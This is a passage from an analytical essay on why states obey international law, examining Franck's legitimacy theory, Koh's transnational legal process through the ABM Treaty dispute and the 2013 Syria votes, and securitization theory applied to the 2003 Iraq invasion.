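Franck's best defence is that people can judge a rule's four properties without knowing whether states obey it. Anyone can decide, for example, which of the two definitions of the continental shelf is clearer. A researcher could grade a set of rules this way and only then look up how often states broke them. Diplomatic immunity would probably score higher than the ban on force, since it is older and clearer and has no equivalent of the veto, and states do seem to respect it more reliably.

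That would clear Franck of circularity, but it would not show that he is right. Every government that receives diplomats also sends them, so it has reason to protect the foreign diplomats it hosts. Keohane says that reciprocity and reputation are the main guarantors of commitments in his own theory, and reciprocity predicts the same result here as legitimacy does. To separate the two, a researcher would need rules that are legitimate but hard to enforce by reciprocity, or the reverse.

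The theory is also hard to test on decisions to attack. Franck claims that legitimacy pulls states toward obeying a rule, but other motives can pull harder. If Israel holds back, we can say the pull was strong enough, and if it bombs, we can say its fear of an Iraqi bomb was stronger. Like realism, the theory can fit either outcome. It is better at explaining how other governments respond, because most of them had much less at stake.

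### From a legitimate rule to a decision

Harold Koh objects that Franck never shows how a rule's legitimacy affects a government's decisions. Even if all of Begin's ministers had thought Article 2(4) clear, venerable, coherent and properly made, the theory does not explain who would have raised it in cabinet or why the others would have listened. In the American debate over Cuba, one can at least name the lawyers who raised the law and the meeting where they did so.

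Hurd similarly criticises political scientists who invoke legitimacy without explaining how it operates. He argues that actors internalise the belief that a rule is legitimate, so that they come to want to obey it. This describes the result better than it explains how it comes about. He also admits that nobody can know an actor's motives conclusively, so he looks for rules whose observance fear and calculation don't explain well. His main example is the sovereignty of other states, which he thinks governments largely take for granted.

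Franck came closer to describing a mechanism in *The Power of Legitimacy and the Legitimacy of Power*. He argued that a state that obeys a rule against its short-run interest makes itself a "hostage" to the rule, which helps to deter others from breaking that rule or another one later. Breaking a rule for a short-run gain makes it easier for others to do so. Ministers could use this argument when deciding whether to bomb a reactor, and might refuse because they do not want their neighbours to think that bombing reactors is normal.

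But the ministers in that example are calculating, so in Hurd's terms the reply rests on long-term self-interest. Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb could mean a second Holocaust, and distant gains from restraint would have mattered little by comparison. Keohane would not see the reliance on self-interest as a problem, since he counts wanting to think well of oneself as part of it. Hurd warns that if self-interest is defined so broadly that it includes every other motive, it can no longer be tested.

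In his 2006 article, Franck was also answering American writers such as Michael Glennon, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who argued after Kosovo and Iraq that law on such matters did little to bind powerful states. He conceded some ground, admitting to "hubris" in his 1995 book, where he had written that lawyers had long since proved international law was really law. He also explained that he had meant his 1970 article, which asked who had killed Article 2(4), as a warning. Against the sceptics he cited the English lawyer Ian Brownlie's observation that national legal orders collapse into revolution or civil war far more often than the international order gives way to illegal force. The comparison is a little unfair, because there are nearly two hundred national legal orders and only one international one.

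### Whether right process is enough

Other critics think Franck was wrong to begin with legitimacy, because a rule can be clear, old and properly made and still protect a tyrant's weapons programme. In 1991, after the war to expel Iraq from Kuwait, the American defence secretary, Dick Cheney, gave a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, inscribed with his thanks, to the man who had commanded Israel's air force at the time of the 1981 raid. The United States had voted to condemn the raid and had never withdrawn that vote. Many people who accept that the raid was illegal still think Israel was right to carry it out, although historians dispute whether it delayed Saddam's bomb or drove him to build a larger programme in secret.

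Hurd's later *Enchanted and Disenchanted International Law* supports part of this criticism. He objects to scholars who presume that following international law is good and wise, and wants them to treat this as an open question. Legitimacy as he defines it is only a belief that a rule ought to be obeyed, so people can see a bad rule as legitimate. The belief can also lead them to break laws that conflict with it.

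Franck worried about putting justice first because everyone has a just cause. In 1988 he noted that the Soviet Union had long claimed a right to fight wars of liberation, and that the UN General Assembly had endorsed colonial peoples' struggle "by all necessary means". He also noted that Kirkpatrick had in effect revived the medieval doctrine of just war on America's behalf in a 1985 speech. If each of these claims created an exception to the ban on force, little of the ban would remain, and it would lose what Franck called its determinacy.

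Franck still wanted to avoid unjust results, because they also damage faith in the process. He eventually proposed keeping the rule and letting a kind of jury excuse some breaches of it. In his 1995 book he had recalled the old verdict in which jurors found "the defendant who stole the horse not guilty". By the 2000s he was arguing that governments, judging mainly through the UN, could similarly condone a technically illegal use of force when the circumstances justified it. In *Power v. Truth*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge accused him of seeking to subvert the Charter's limits on force in this way.

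The two Israeli strikes show that such a jury needs an attacker who admits the act and a victim who asks for a verdict. In 1981 Israel admitted the strike and gave its reasons, and Iraq asked the Security Council to judge it. The Council could have been lenient, but it condemned the strike, though without imposing a penalty. In 2007 Israel did not admit the strike, and Syria did not ask for a verdict. The silence that followed may have reflected leniency, approval or indifference, and no government had to say which.

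## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty dispute, 1985 to 2002: Koh's transnational legal process

Koh objected that Franck's theory includes nobody who brings rules into a government's decisions. Koh's own theory, transnational legal process, is largely about the people who do this. One of his examples is the American dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States signed with the Soviet Union in 1972. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the treaty that would let it develop and test missile defences in space. Senators, former officials and private groups fought the new reading for years, and the old one prevailed. But in 2002 the United States lawfully withdrew from the treaty.

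### How a rule gets into a government

Koh (1999), in *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, describes a process with three phases. The first is interaction, in which somebody challenges a government's conduct before a body that can pronounce on the law, such as a court, a legislature or a treaty organisation. The challenge forces an interpretation of what the rule requires in that case. If the challenger succeeds, the government internalises the interpretation by making it part of its own laws and routines, and officials keep following it after the challenge ends.

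Private people often start this process. Koh calls them norm entrepreneurs, and his examples range from William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, to Princess Diana, who campaigned against landmines. They look for sponsors in office. The activists who began the landmine campaign in Washington in 1991 found Senator Patrick Leahy, who got Congress to ban American exports of the mines for a year. They later found Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, who backed the negotiations that produced a treaty. Government lawyers, less visibly, keep policy in line with rules the state has already adopted.

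An incident in 1992 shows how an internalised rule can affect what officials do. The US Coast Guard stopped a boat of Haitian refugees ten miles off Florida and prepared to send them back. American policy was to return Haitians caught on the high seas but to bring those in American waters ashore for a hearing. The United States had extended its waters from three miles to twelve in 1988, and the Coast Guard had written the new limit into its procedures. After someone pointed a Justice Department official to a legal opinion on the change, the Coast Guard consulted lawyers and the refugees came ashore.

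Koh distinguishes three forms of internalisation. It is social when a norm has so much public legitimacy that people generally follow it, political when a country's elites accept the norm and press for it as policy, and legal when the executive, the legislature or the courts make it part of domestic law. The order varies. The United States helped to draft the Genocide Convention in 1948 but did not finish writing it into American law until 1988, long after the public had accepted the norm. With torture, the courts acted early, letting victims of foreign torturers sue in America from 1980. Congress drew on those rulings for a statute in the early 1990s, and the statute helped to persuade reluctant officials to accept the UN's convention against torture.

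Koh admits that the process works only "sporadically", and he had himself lost a case in which he tried to use it. He and his students sued to stop the US government from returning Haitians caught at sea, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1993. The government changed its policy the next year, after pressure from the Congressional Black Caucus and others.

### What Koh thinks the other theories miss

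Koh calls the managerial model "horizontal" because it mostly concerns governments talking to one another. He accepts the model but considers it incomplete, and he focuses on the "vertical" process that brings a rule down into a state's own institutions. If Canada wants Japan to join the landmine treaty, its diplomats will lobby Tokyo, but campaigners and citizens will also argue with Japanese officials. Once Japan has its own law against landmines, Canada's lobbying matters much less.

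The criticism is slightly too harsh on the Chayeses, who noticed that bureaucrats treat a ratified treaty as one more rule to follow. But their remedies for a breach come mainly from outside the state.

Koh argues, against Franck, that compliance pull is another name for a norm that a state has internalised and that its peers help to enforce. He gives the example of littering, which most people avoid when others are watching. He attributes this to habit and pressure from neighbours, not to any quality of the rule against littering. He thinks theorists of self-interest make a different mistake by picturing a state that calculates afresh each time whether to comply, like a driver who decides at the start of each journey whether a seat belt is worth fastening.

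Koh keeps these theories as part of his own explanation. He thinks power, interest, legitimacy, community and legal process combine to explain why states obey, much as tickets, insurance, slogans and cars that beep until the driver buckles up combined to get Americans to wear seat belts. That is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since any rule that states keep will fit some mixture of the five.

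### The new reading of 1985

The ABM Treaty limited each side to a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. The idea was that two countries have less reason to build more missiles or to fire first if neither can shield itself. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in orbit.

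In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of missile defenses based on new technologies such as lasers. The argument came from Abraham Sofaer, who held Abram Chayes's old post as the State Department's Legal Adviser. The treaty defined an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, so Sofaer reasoned that a laser fell outside the definition. In an agreed statement attached to the treaty, the two sides said they would discuss limits on systems using other physical principles. Sofaer took this to mean that they had not yet banned testing such systems.

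On the traditional reading, "currently" merely described the technology of 1972, Article V covered anything based in space, and the agreed statement dealt with exotic systems at fixed sites on land. Nixon's officials had given the Senate that reading before it approved the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected Sofaer's version, and so did the Chayeses, in a law review article that called it a "caper". NATO allies also objected. Eight days after McFarlane's broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz announced a compromise. He said the broad reading was legally correct, but the United States would keep to the old one as a matter of policy.

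A policy is easier to change than a legal obligation, and by early 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was pressing Reagan to change this one. But the Democrats had just won the Senate, and Sam Nunn, who had a hawkish reputation, now chaired its Armed Services Committee. Nunn warned Reagan of a constitutional confrontation. In March he gave three speeches on the Senate floor about what officials had told senators in 1972, how both governments had behaved since, and what the secret negotiating record contained. He found that none of it supported the new reading.

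Congress then barred spending on any missile-defence tests not in a Pentagon plan that complied with the traditional reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it required the United States to interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time of approval. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, never conceded the legal point but kept within the old limits. In July 1993 the Clinton administration formally restored the traditional reading.

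The dispute follows Koh's phases closely. McFarlane's broadcast gave opponents something to contest, the Senate served as the forum for interpretation, and the spending law wrote the Senate's interpretation into domestic law. There was little social internalisation, because few Americans had any view on Article V. Congress controlled the money, so nobody had to persuade Weinberger, and in Koh's terms the Reagan administration complied without obeying.

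Reagan may have given up little by showing restraint, because weapons in orbit were many years away and he wanted arms agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev. Still, Weinberger would hardly have fought for the broad reading if the old one had restricted nothing. Senators may also have been defending their own role in treaty-making rather than international law. That is less of a problem for Koh's theory, because a rule is safer when a powerful domestic institution has selfish reasons to protect it.

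The Soviet side of the dispute fits Koh's theory less well. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the text did not allow one. American officials complained for years. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation, and his government agreed to dismantle the radar. No Soviet legislature had cut off the funds. Foreign pressure and a new leadership seem to have been enough, which fits the managerial model at least as well as Koh's.

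### Leaving the treaty

Article XV allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, citing the danger of missiles from hostile states and of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress. A judge dismissed the case six months after the withdrawal took effect. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, and Russia renounced an arms treaty that had never come into force.

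Events in the months before the notice give Koh's theory some support. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who thought the treaty obsolete, postponed several tests because they might have violated it. Even officials who despised the treaty would not break it while it was in force. But the long dispute over its meaning had not made the treaty noticeably harder to leave.

Other governments have since used their treaties' exit clauses. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all afraid of Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty that Koh had held up as a model. In *Trump vs. International Law*, Fatima (2018) describes Koh's strategy for resisting President Trump as making "institutional exits too difficult or politically costly". According to another essay with the same main title, Opinio Juris' *Trump vs. International Law* (2018), Koh expected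 that lawsuits would almost certainly follow if Trump gave notice of leaving the Paris climate agreement. No court stopped Trump from leaving it in 2020, or from leaving again in 2026 after President Biden had rejoined.

States cannot withdraw from the ban on force by giving six months' notice, as the parties to the ABM Treaty could. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, and the ICJ held in Nicaragua's case that customary law forbids aggression independently of the Charter. A government that wants to attack its neighbour has to break the rule or reinterpret it, as Reagan's lawyers tried to do with Article V of the ABM Treaty.

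### Whether the process reaches a decision to attack

The United States has done little to make the ban on force part of its domestic law, which is Koh's test of legal internalisation. A 1989 Justice Department memorandum holds that the Constitution does not require the president to comply with the UN Charter. The Trump administration relied on that memorandum for its attack on Venezuela in January 2026, according to the Center for International Policy's *Illegality without Consequences?*. British law is not much stricter. In 2006 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression was a crime under international law but not under English law, because Parliament had never made it one. Germany's constitution, by contrast, bans preparations for a war of aggression and requires the state to punish them.

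When domestic law constrains an attack, it usually does so through rules about who must approve it. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, perhaps well over a thousand. The American and British governments blamed President Assad and prepared to bomb Syria. Russia would have vetoed any Security Council authorisation, so Prime Minister David Cameron's government claimed a right of humanitarian intervention, which most states do not recognise. Cameron recalled Parliament. The Labour opposition demanded better evidence and a clear legal basis, and on 29 August the House of Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272. Cameron immediately said he would respect the result.

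Two days later President Obama, whose ships were ready to fire, announced that he would ask Congress to approve the attack first. He told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in 2016 that the British vote had been one of his reasons. Another was that Assad might survive the missiles and boast that the United States had acted unlawfully without a UN mandate. Congress looked likely to refuse, but before it could vote, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons, and Obama called off the attack.

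This is the best evidence that something like Koh's process can stop an attack, even across a border, but it is modest evidence. Many members of Parliament were thinking of Iraq, some doubted the intelligence, and neither country's safety was at stake. Cameron was also following a recent British convention about consulting the Commons, not Article 2(4). In April 2018, after another chemical attack, Britain joined American and French strikes on Syria without a prior vote in either the Commons or Congress. Parliament was in recess, and Theresa May explained her decision to the Commons afterwards.

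May's government avoided a vote by moving quickly, and attacks differ from treaty disputes largely in their speed. Opponents of the new ABM reading had eight years to fight it, and the administration needed new money from Congress in each of them. A bombing raid usually relies on aircraft and munitions that the legislature has already paid for. Opponents also have to know about a raid beforehand, and Israel kept its raid on the Syrian reactor secret. Transnational legal process can therefore stop an attack only if the plan becomes public early enough for opponents to act, and a legislature or court can refuse something the government needs before the aircraft take off.

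Government lawyers can act faster than a legislature and may hear about secret plans, but they can loosen a rule as well as enforce it. Koh, the theory's best-known advocate, twice supplied an interpretation that permitted force, though he had serious arguments both times. In 2011, as Obama's Legal Adviser (a post he held from 2009 to 2013), he told the Senate that the American bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the 1973 law that makes presidents end them after sixty days unless Congress approves. The Justice Department's lawyers had disagreed, and Obama had sided with Koh. In 2013, after leaving the government, Koh argued that a strike on Syria could be lawful on humanitarian grounds.

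His more recent work is gloomy about what happens inside the executive. Koh (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Executive*, recalls that meetings once had one lawyer from each department, but later had as many as ten from the defence and intelligence agencies and still only one each from State and Justice. He adds that presidents can use special operations, artificial intelligence and cyberweapons with almost no oversight from Congress. He also writes that officials who feel beleaguered find it more efficient to act alone and ask forgiveness later.

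### Whether obedience is the right measure

In a review of Koh's 2018 book, *The Trump Administration and International Law*, the international lawyer Monica Hakimi objects that he, like the realists, judges law by whether it produces the outcomes it prescribes. She thinks he does rather little to show that those outcomes are good. For example, Koh credits international law with a system to end war, but the law also permits some wars, and anyone who defends the system has to defend its permitting them.

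Hakimi thinks that much of law's value comes instead from committing people to a certain way of arguing about public power, which lets people in different countries discuss what is happening, why, and whether to do anything about it. By that standard, the ABM dispute went well even before Congress acted on the budget, because Sofaer and Nunn both accepted that the text and the record should settle it.

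Her point is a good corrective to counting breaches. A government that bombs its neighbour and then argues carefully about Article 51 may do less damage to the legal order than one that gives no reasons. But both have used force, and her point doesn't explain why states sometimes hold back, which a theory of restraint has to do.

### "He's not winning"

Koh argued in his 2018 book that transnational legal process was restraining Trump. He summed up the book by saying of Trump, "he's not winning", according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *US Presidential Power and Its Limits*. He reasoned that American and international law were so intertwined that officials, courts and allies kept returning to established patterns, whatever the president wanted.

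Critics doubted this at the time. Goldsmith (2019), in *Review of Harold Hongju Koh, The Trump Administration and International Law*, concluded that Koh overstated the effect. The lawsuits against Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries had been a prominent example of resistance. However, Opinio Juris noted that the arguments that won in the lower courts came from American constitutional and administrative law, and that even these failed to win a majority of the Supreme Court. Koh replied, in Opinio Juris' *International Law vs. Donald Trump* (2018), that lawyers had little choice but to sue once officials claimed a presidential authority that "may not be questioned". This defends the decision to sue but does not show that the lawsuits worked.

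In 2025 Koh wrote that unilateral action by the executive had reached "crisis proportions". He describes a self-reinforcing pattern in which presidents act, Congress acquiesces and the courts defer. He also writes that in Trump's first term the other branches "rarely checked" his claims of emergency power, which is hard to reconcile with Koh's confidence in 2018. An analysis carried by WITA, the Washington International Trade Association, is more favorable to the earlier book. It finds that resistance by American and international officials blunted several first-term policies, but that Trump is overcoming that resistance in his second term.

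Koh could answer that he never promised the process would succeed, and that it depends on people choosing to use it. But in that case his theory explains how restraint succeeds and is little help in predicting when it will.

Events in early 2026 suggest that Koh's process restrains some kinds of decision much better than others. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs shortly before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. The tariff case depended on an American statute, but it had what Koh's process needs, because the tariffs were public, they stayed in force for months, and importers who had paid them could sue. Koh called the attack on Iran a "war of choice" that was unlawful under both American and international law, according to Practice Source's *Law school professors say strikes on Iran violate international law*, but nobody had a comparable chance to challenge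 it before the bombing began.

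## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: how threats presented as existential suspend ordinary rules

Opponents of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had most of what Koh's process requires. The American and British governments argued for war in public for months, the legislatures of both countries voted on it, and the Security Council debated it while UN inspectors worked in Iraq. The invasion began on 20 March anyway. Iraq had not attacked the invaders, the Council had not clearly authorised the invasion, and most international lawyers thought the war illegal. One explanation comes from securitization theory, which holds that people will let a government do things they would normally refuse if they accept that survival is at stake.

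### How a problem becomes an emergency

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, gave the fullest account of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They hold that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone claims that it threatens survival and others accept the claim, whether or not the danger is real.

The idea comes from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin pointed out that people do some things simply by speaking. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to betting, promising or naming a ship. A promise is neither true nor false, but it can succeed or fail. Stritzel (2007) explains in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* that scholars who take this view ask less whether a threat is real than what happens because a leader announces it. This approach is useful for Iraq because the weapons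 at the centre of the case for war turned out not to exist.

The speaker, or "securitizing actor", is usually a political leader. The "referent object" is whatever the speaker says must survive, such as a state, a nation or an economy. The audience is the people who have to accept the claim.

People are more likely to accept a claim that a threat is existential under three conditions. First, the claim follows what the school calls the grammar of security, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way to escape before reaching it. Some strategists now describe a rival's lead in AI in much the same way. Second, the speaker holds a position that gives the claim authority. Third, the threat resembles something people already fear, such as tanks at the border.

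A leader who calls a threat existential has made only a securitizing move. Securitization succeeds when the audience accepts the claim and so tolerates measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind", in the book's phrase.

If the theory is right, even obedience in Koh's sense can fail, because officials who would normally rule out an unprovoked attack may decide that their usual judgment does not apply.

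### The case for acting early

President George W. Bush's administration published *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2002) a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the preface, Bush promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The administration acknowledged in a later passage, reprinted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*, that lawyers had often allowed pre-emption only against an imminent threat, usually an army, navy or air force visibly preparing to attack. It proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to terrorists and hostile states that could hide their weapons and use them without warning. According to the extract in Brookings' *Preventive force in US national security strategy*, the administration was prepared to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

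O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The new national security strategy and preemption*, observed that the administration had stretched the word "preemption" to cover preventive war. The administration claimed a right of self-defence and loosened the word that limits it, rather than claiming that danger had put the United States above the law.

Dick Cheney, now vice president, said in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In September the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Bush warned in October against waiting for a smoking gun that might take the form of a mushroom cloud. American intelligence agencies were less definite about timing. That month they judged that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year if it bought the fissile material abroad, but otherwise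 probably not before 2007.

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered both old shells filled with mustard gas, which many governments suspected Iraq of keeping, and nuclear bombs, which could destroy a city. This vagueness was useful because a listener who believed Iraq had the shells could easily come away fearing the bombs. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article about the language of those months, treats the ritual repetition of such phrases as itself a form of securitization.

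### One claim, several audiences

Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, put much the same claim to several audiences, with different results.

| Audience | Date | Decision | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | 10–11 October 2002 | Approved the use of force, 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate | Bush could invade when he chose |
| UN Security Council | 8 November 2002 | Adopted resolution 1441 unanimously | Inspectors returned to Iraq |
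| Turkish parliament | 1 March 2003 | 264 for admitting American troops and 250 against, just short of the majority required | The US army could not invade from Turkey |
| UN Security Council | 17 March 2003 | No vote, because the sponsors gave up on a further resolution | No new authority for war |
| House of Commons | 18 March 2003 | Approved the war, 412 to 149 | British troops took part |

A legislator could vote for the American resolution without wanting war. Senator Hillary Clinton voted for it and said she hoped bipartisan support would make success at the UN more likely and war less likely.

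In Britain many people believed Iraq was a threat but opposed the war. LSE's *British political identity and Iraq* reports that polls before the invasion consistently found that a majority thought Iraq threatened the United Kingdom. Yet more than a million people marched against the war in London, according to a thesis by Strong (2012), which describes Blair as overruling both the public and members of his own party.

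Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, explains this by dividing securitization into two stages. People first decide whether something is a security threat (the "stage of identification"), then whether to allow extraordinary means of dealing with it (the "stage of mobilization"). Roe thinks the public's "moral" support was valuable at the stage of identification, but Parliament's "formal" support for the means was more important. Blair could therefore go to war without persuading most of the marchers, provided he persuaded enough MPs.

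Blair nearly lost the support of his own party. Before the main vote, 139 Labour MPs backed an amendment saying that the case for war was not yet proven. It lost by 396 votes to 217, but Blair needed Conservative support to defeat it comfortably. Parliament's support was also less formal than Roe's term implies, because a British prime minister could legally send troops without asking the Commons. Blair chose to hold a vote under pressure from colleagues, which helped create the convention that stopped Cameron from bombing Syria in 2013.

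Roe's two stages alone do not explain why so many people accepted the threat but opposed the war. *British political identity and Iraq* attributes the protests largely to the UN's standing in Britain as an authority on security. On that account, people could agree with Blair about Saddam Hussein and still think the decision to fight belonged to the Security Council. Polls in early 2003 fit this explanation, since most Britons said they would support a war with UN approval and only a minority would support one without it. That difference is some of the best evidence that the Charter's rules affected public opinion, though people may have valued UN approval as a sign that other countries had checked the case for war.

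Something like Roe's distinction also fits the Security Council. All fifteen members agreed in resolution 1441 that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations to disarm, and that its defiance threatened international peace. The United States, Britain and Spain then sought a second resolution to clear the way for war. It needed nine votes and no veto. Only Bulgaria openly joined the three sponsors, six members remained uncommitted, and President Jacques Chirac said on 10 March that France would vote no. British ministers blamed him for the failure, but they probably lacked nine votes anyway.

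Foreign leaders could accept or reject Bush's claim, and could repeat it to their own publics. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize*, a 2024 conference paper, argues that Britain and Germany took opposite courses because Blair chose to present Iraq as a security threat and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder chose not to. It attributes the difference to how each man personally saw the danger. Schröder also faced an election in September 2002, and opposing the war helped him win it.

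Wertman and Kaunert (2023) argue that scholars need to work out which audiences a speaker must persuade and why others are dispensable. In this case, that depended mostly on what each audience could withhold. Congress could refuse money and authority. The Commons could probably have ended Blair's career, and Turkey's parliament could deny the Americans a northern front. The Security Council could deny the Americans only a clear legal mandate, which they were prepared to do without. The marchers could threaten Blair with defeat at an election two years away.

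### The lawyers and the old resolutions

The United States and Britain argued that three Security Council resolutions together already authorised the war, and neither told the Council that the danger from Iraq had suspended the UN Charter. In 1990, resolution 678 allowed states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. In 1991, resolution 687 set the terms of a ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. In 2002, resolution 1441 found Iraq in breach of those terms and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The two governments argued that if Iraq failed to comply, the ceasefire would lapse and the 1990 authorisation would revive.

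The usual objection is that the ceasefire belonged to the Council, so only the Council could end it. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, had assured other members that resolution 1441 contained no "hidden triggers", and the text provided for the Council to meet again if Iraq failed to cooperate. The British and American governments replied that the members had promised only to meet and consider the matter, not to take another decision. The text can be read that way, though it would have been odd for France and Russia to agree to that.

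On 7 March the British Attorney General, Peter Goldsmith, told Blair in a confidential opinion that there was a reasonable case for relying on the old resolutions, but that a second resolution would be the safest course and a court might well disagree with him. He also said that international law recognised no broad right to pre-empt future dangers. The head of the armed forces, Admiral Michael Boyce, then asked for a plain statement that the war would be lawful. On 17 March Goldsmith told Parliament in a short written answer that authority for the war existed, without mentioning his doubts.

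The senior lawyers at the Foreign Office disagreed with him. One of them, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned, writing that an unlawful use of force on such a scale amounted to "the crime of aggression".

The United States also relied mainly on the old resolutions in its letter to the Security Council on 20 March, and added that it was acting to defend itself and others from the Iraqi threat. The doctrine it had announced prominently six months earlier played only a small part in its official legal case.

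### Whether legal argument counts against the theory

The Copenhagen School expects a government to be released from rules when it succeeds in presenting a threat as existential, which the School calls securitization. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Floyd traces the School's idea of an emergency to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who thought a sovereign decides whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. The Iraq decision looked very different, because Bush obtained a vote from Congress, Blair obtained one from Parliament that the law did not require, and both governments produced legal arguments.

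Floyd observes that few modern securitizations take Schmitt's form. If so, Iraq is not an anomaly, but securitization theory has to make a weaker claim. Perhaps fear of Iraq's weapons made the audience less demanding about what satisfied the rule, rather than making it drop the rule. An MP who believed that Iraq could fire chemical weapons at 45 minutes' notice had a motive to accept the Attorney General's written answer without asking how he had reached it.

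That seems plausible but is hard to show, because MPs also voted out of loyalty to Blair, concern for the American alliance and hatred of Saddam's rule. *British political identity and Iraq* finds that Parliament most often described Iraq as undemocratic. The weaker claim also makes the theory harder to refute. If both open defiance of a rule and a strained reading of an old resolution count as suspending the rule, almost any disputed war will qualify.

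The British debate shows where law might have restrained a government. Boyce wanted assurance that the war was legal before sending his forces into action, and many Labour MPs wanted the same before voting. If the Attorney General had advised that it was illegal, Blair would have found it very hard to take part. But Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had said on 11 March that the United States could manage without British troops, so such advice would probably have kept Britain out of the invasion without preventing it.

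### Context, images and routine

Critics of the Copenhagen School mostly think it pays too much attention to the speaker. Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist whose work Roe builds on, argued in 2005 that securitization depends on the audience and on the circumstances in which it hears the claim. He blamed the school's thin treatment of audiences on its reliance on Austin, whose examples are acts performed mostly by saying the words, such as naming a ship, which doesn't require persuading the onlookers.

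Stritzel makes a related complaint that the 1998 book contains two theories. In one, declaring an emergency is enough to create it. In the other, the speaker and audience negotiate over whether an emergency exists. The Iraq case supports the second theory, because the same claim worked in Washington but failed in Ankara and at the UN. Stritzel also asks how the model applies to a dictator, who can often act without anyone's consent. The theory may therefore explain less about a decision in Moscow or Beijing, unless the relevant audience is a small group of generals and party leaders.

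McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, argues that securitization theory is too narrow in three ways. One is that it considers only speech, although pictures and routine official practices can also persuade people that they are in danger. By 2002, pictures of the World Trade Center had probably frightened Americans more than any passage in the National Security Strategy. American and British aircraft had also routinely patrolled large parts of Iraqi airspace since the early 1990s, bombing Iraqi air defences when challenged, while UN sanctions restricted the country's trade. Blair therefore did not have to turn Iraq into a security problem, because Britain had already treated it as one for more than a decade.

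McDonald also objects to the idea that an issue becomes a security threat at one moment, using Blair's case as an example. Depending on how one reads the school's work, that moment could have been Blair's warnings about Iraqi weapons, the Commons vote or the invasion itself. If a researcher chooses the invasion, securitization succeeds by definition, since every war that happens will count as securitized. Roe's stages are an improvement because they allow for a claim that succeeds with the public but fails, or nearly fails, in Parliament.

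McDonald also objects that the school defines security only by threats, and so neglects what people want to protect and how they think it should be protected. Many of the British protesters, for example, agreed with Blair about the threat but thought the world would be safer if the UN controlled the use of force than if the United States and Britain did.

A contributor to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva adds that securitization theory describes a process without fully explaining what causes it, and neglects the contest between rival speakers. There was such a contest over Iraq. On 14 February 2003 the French foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, told the Security Council that inspections were producing results and that force could only be a last resort. He drew applause, which is rare in the chamber. Villepin did not present Iraq as an existential threat, and he and his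 allies were more persuasive in the Council than the Americans.

### The case for ordinary politics

Wæver has consistently preferred desecuritization, his term for taking an issue off the security agenda and returning it to ordinary politics. He developed his ideas partly from 1980s Eastern Europe, where communist governments treated dissent as a threat to the state. According to Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum*, the theory came with a general recommendation to debate issues such as religion and the environment in their own terms. Wæver thinks that calling something a security threat closes off debate and lets leaders claim the right to use whatever means they choose. He accepts that this is sometimes justified but usually regards it as a failure of politics.

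Continuing the inspections was the closest option to ordinary politics in the case of Iraq. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that resolving the main remaining questions would take months, not weeks or years. Mohamed ElBaradei, whose agency handled the nuclear inspections, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He also said that documents supposedly showing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. Council members could weigh such findings and change their minds only if they had time.

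But Iraq had kept inspectors out for almost four years before it let them return in November 2002, as American troops were gathering in the region. Without the threat of war, which depended on presenting Iraq as an emergency, there would probably have been no inspections to continue. McDonald has a different reservation, which is that people who object to a security policy can keep talking about security and dispute what the word means. When the Turkish government defended its treatment of the Kurds as a security matter in the 1990s, Amnesty International replied with a report called *Turkey: No Security Without Human Rights*.

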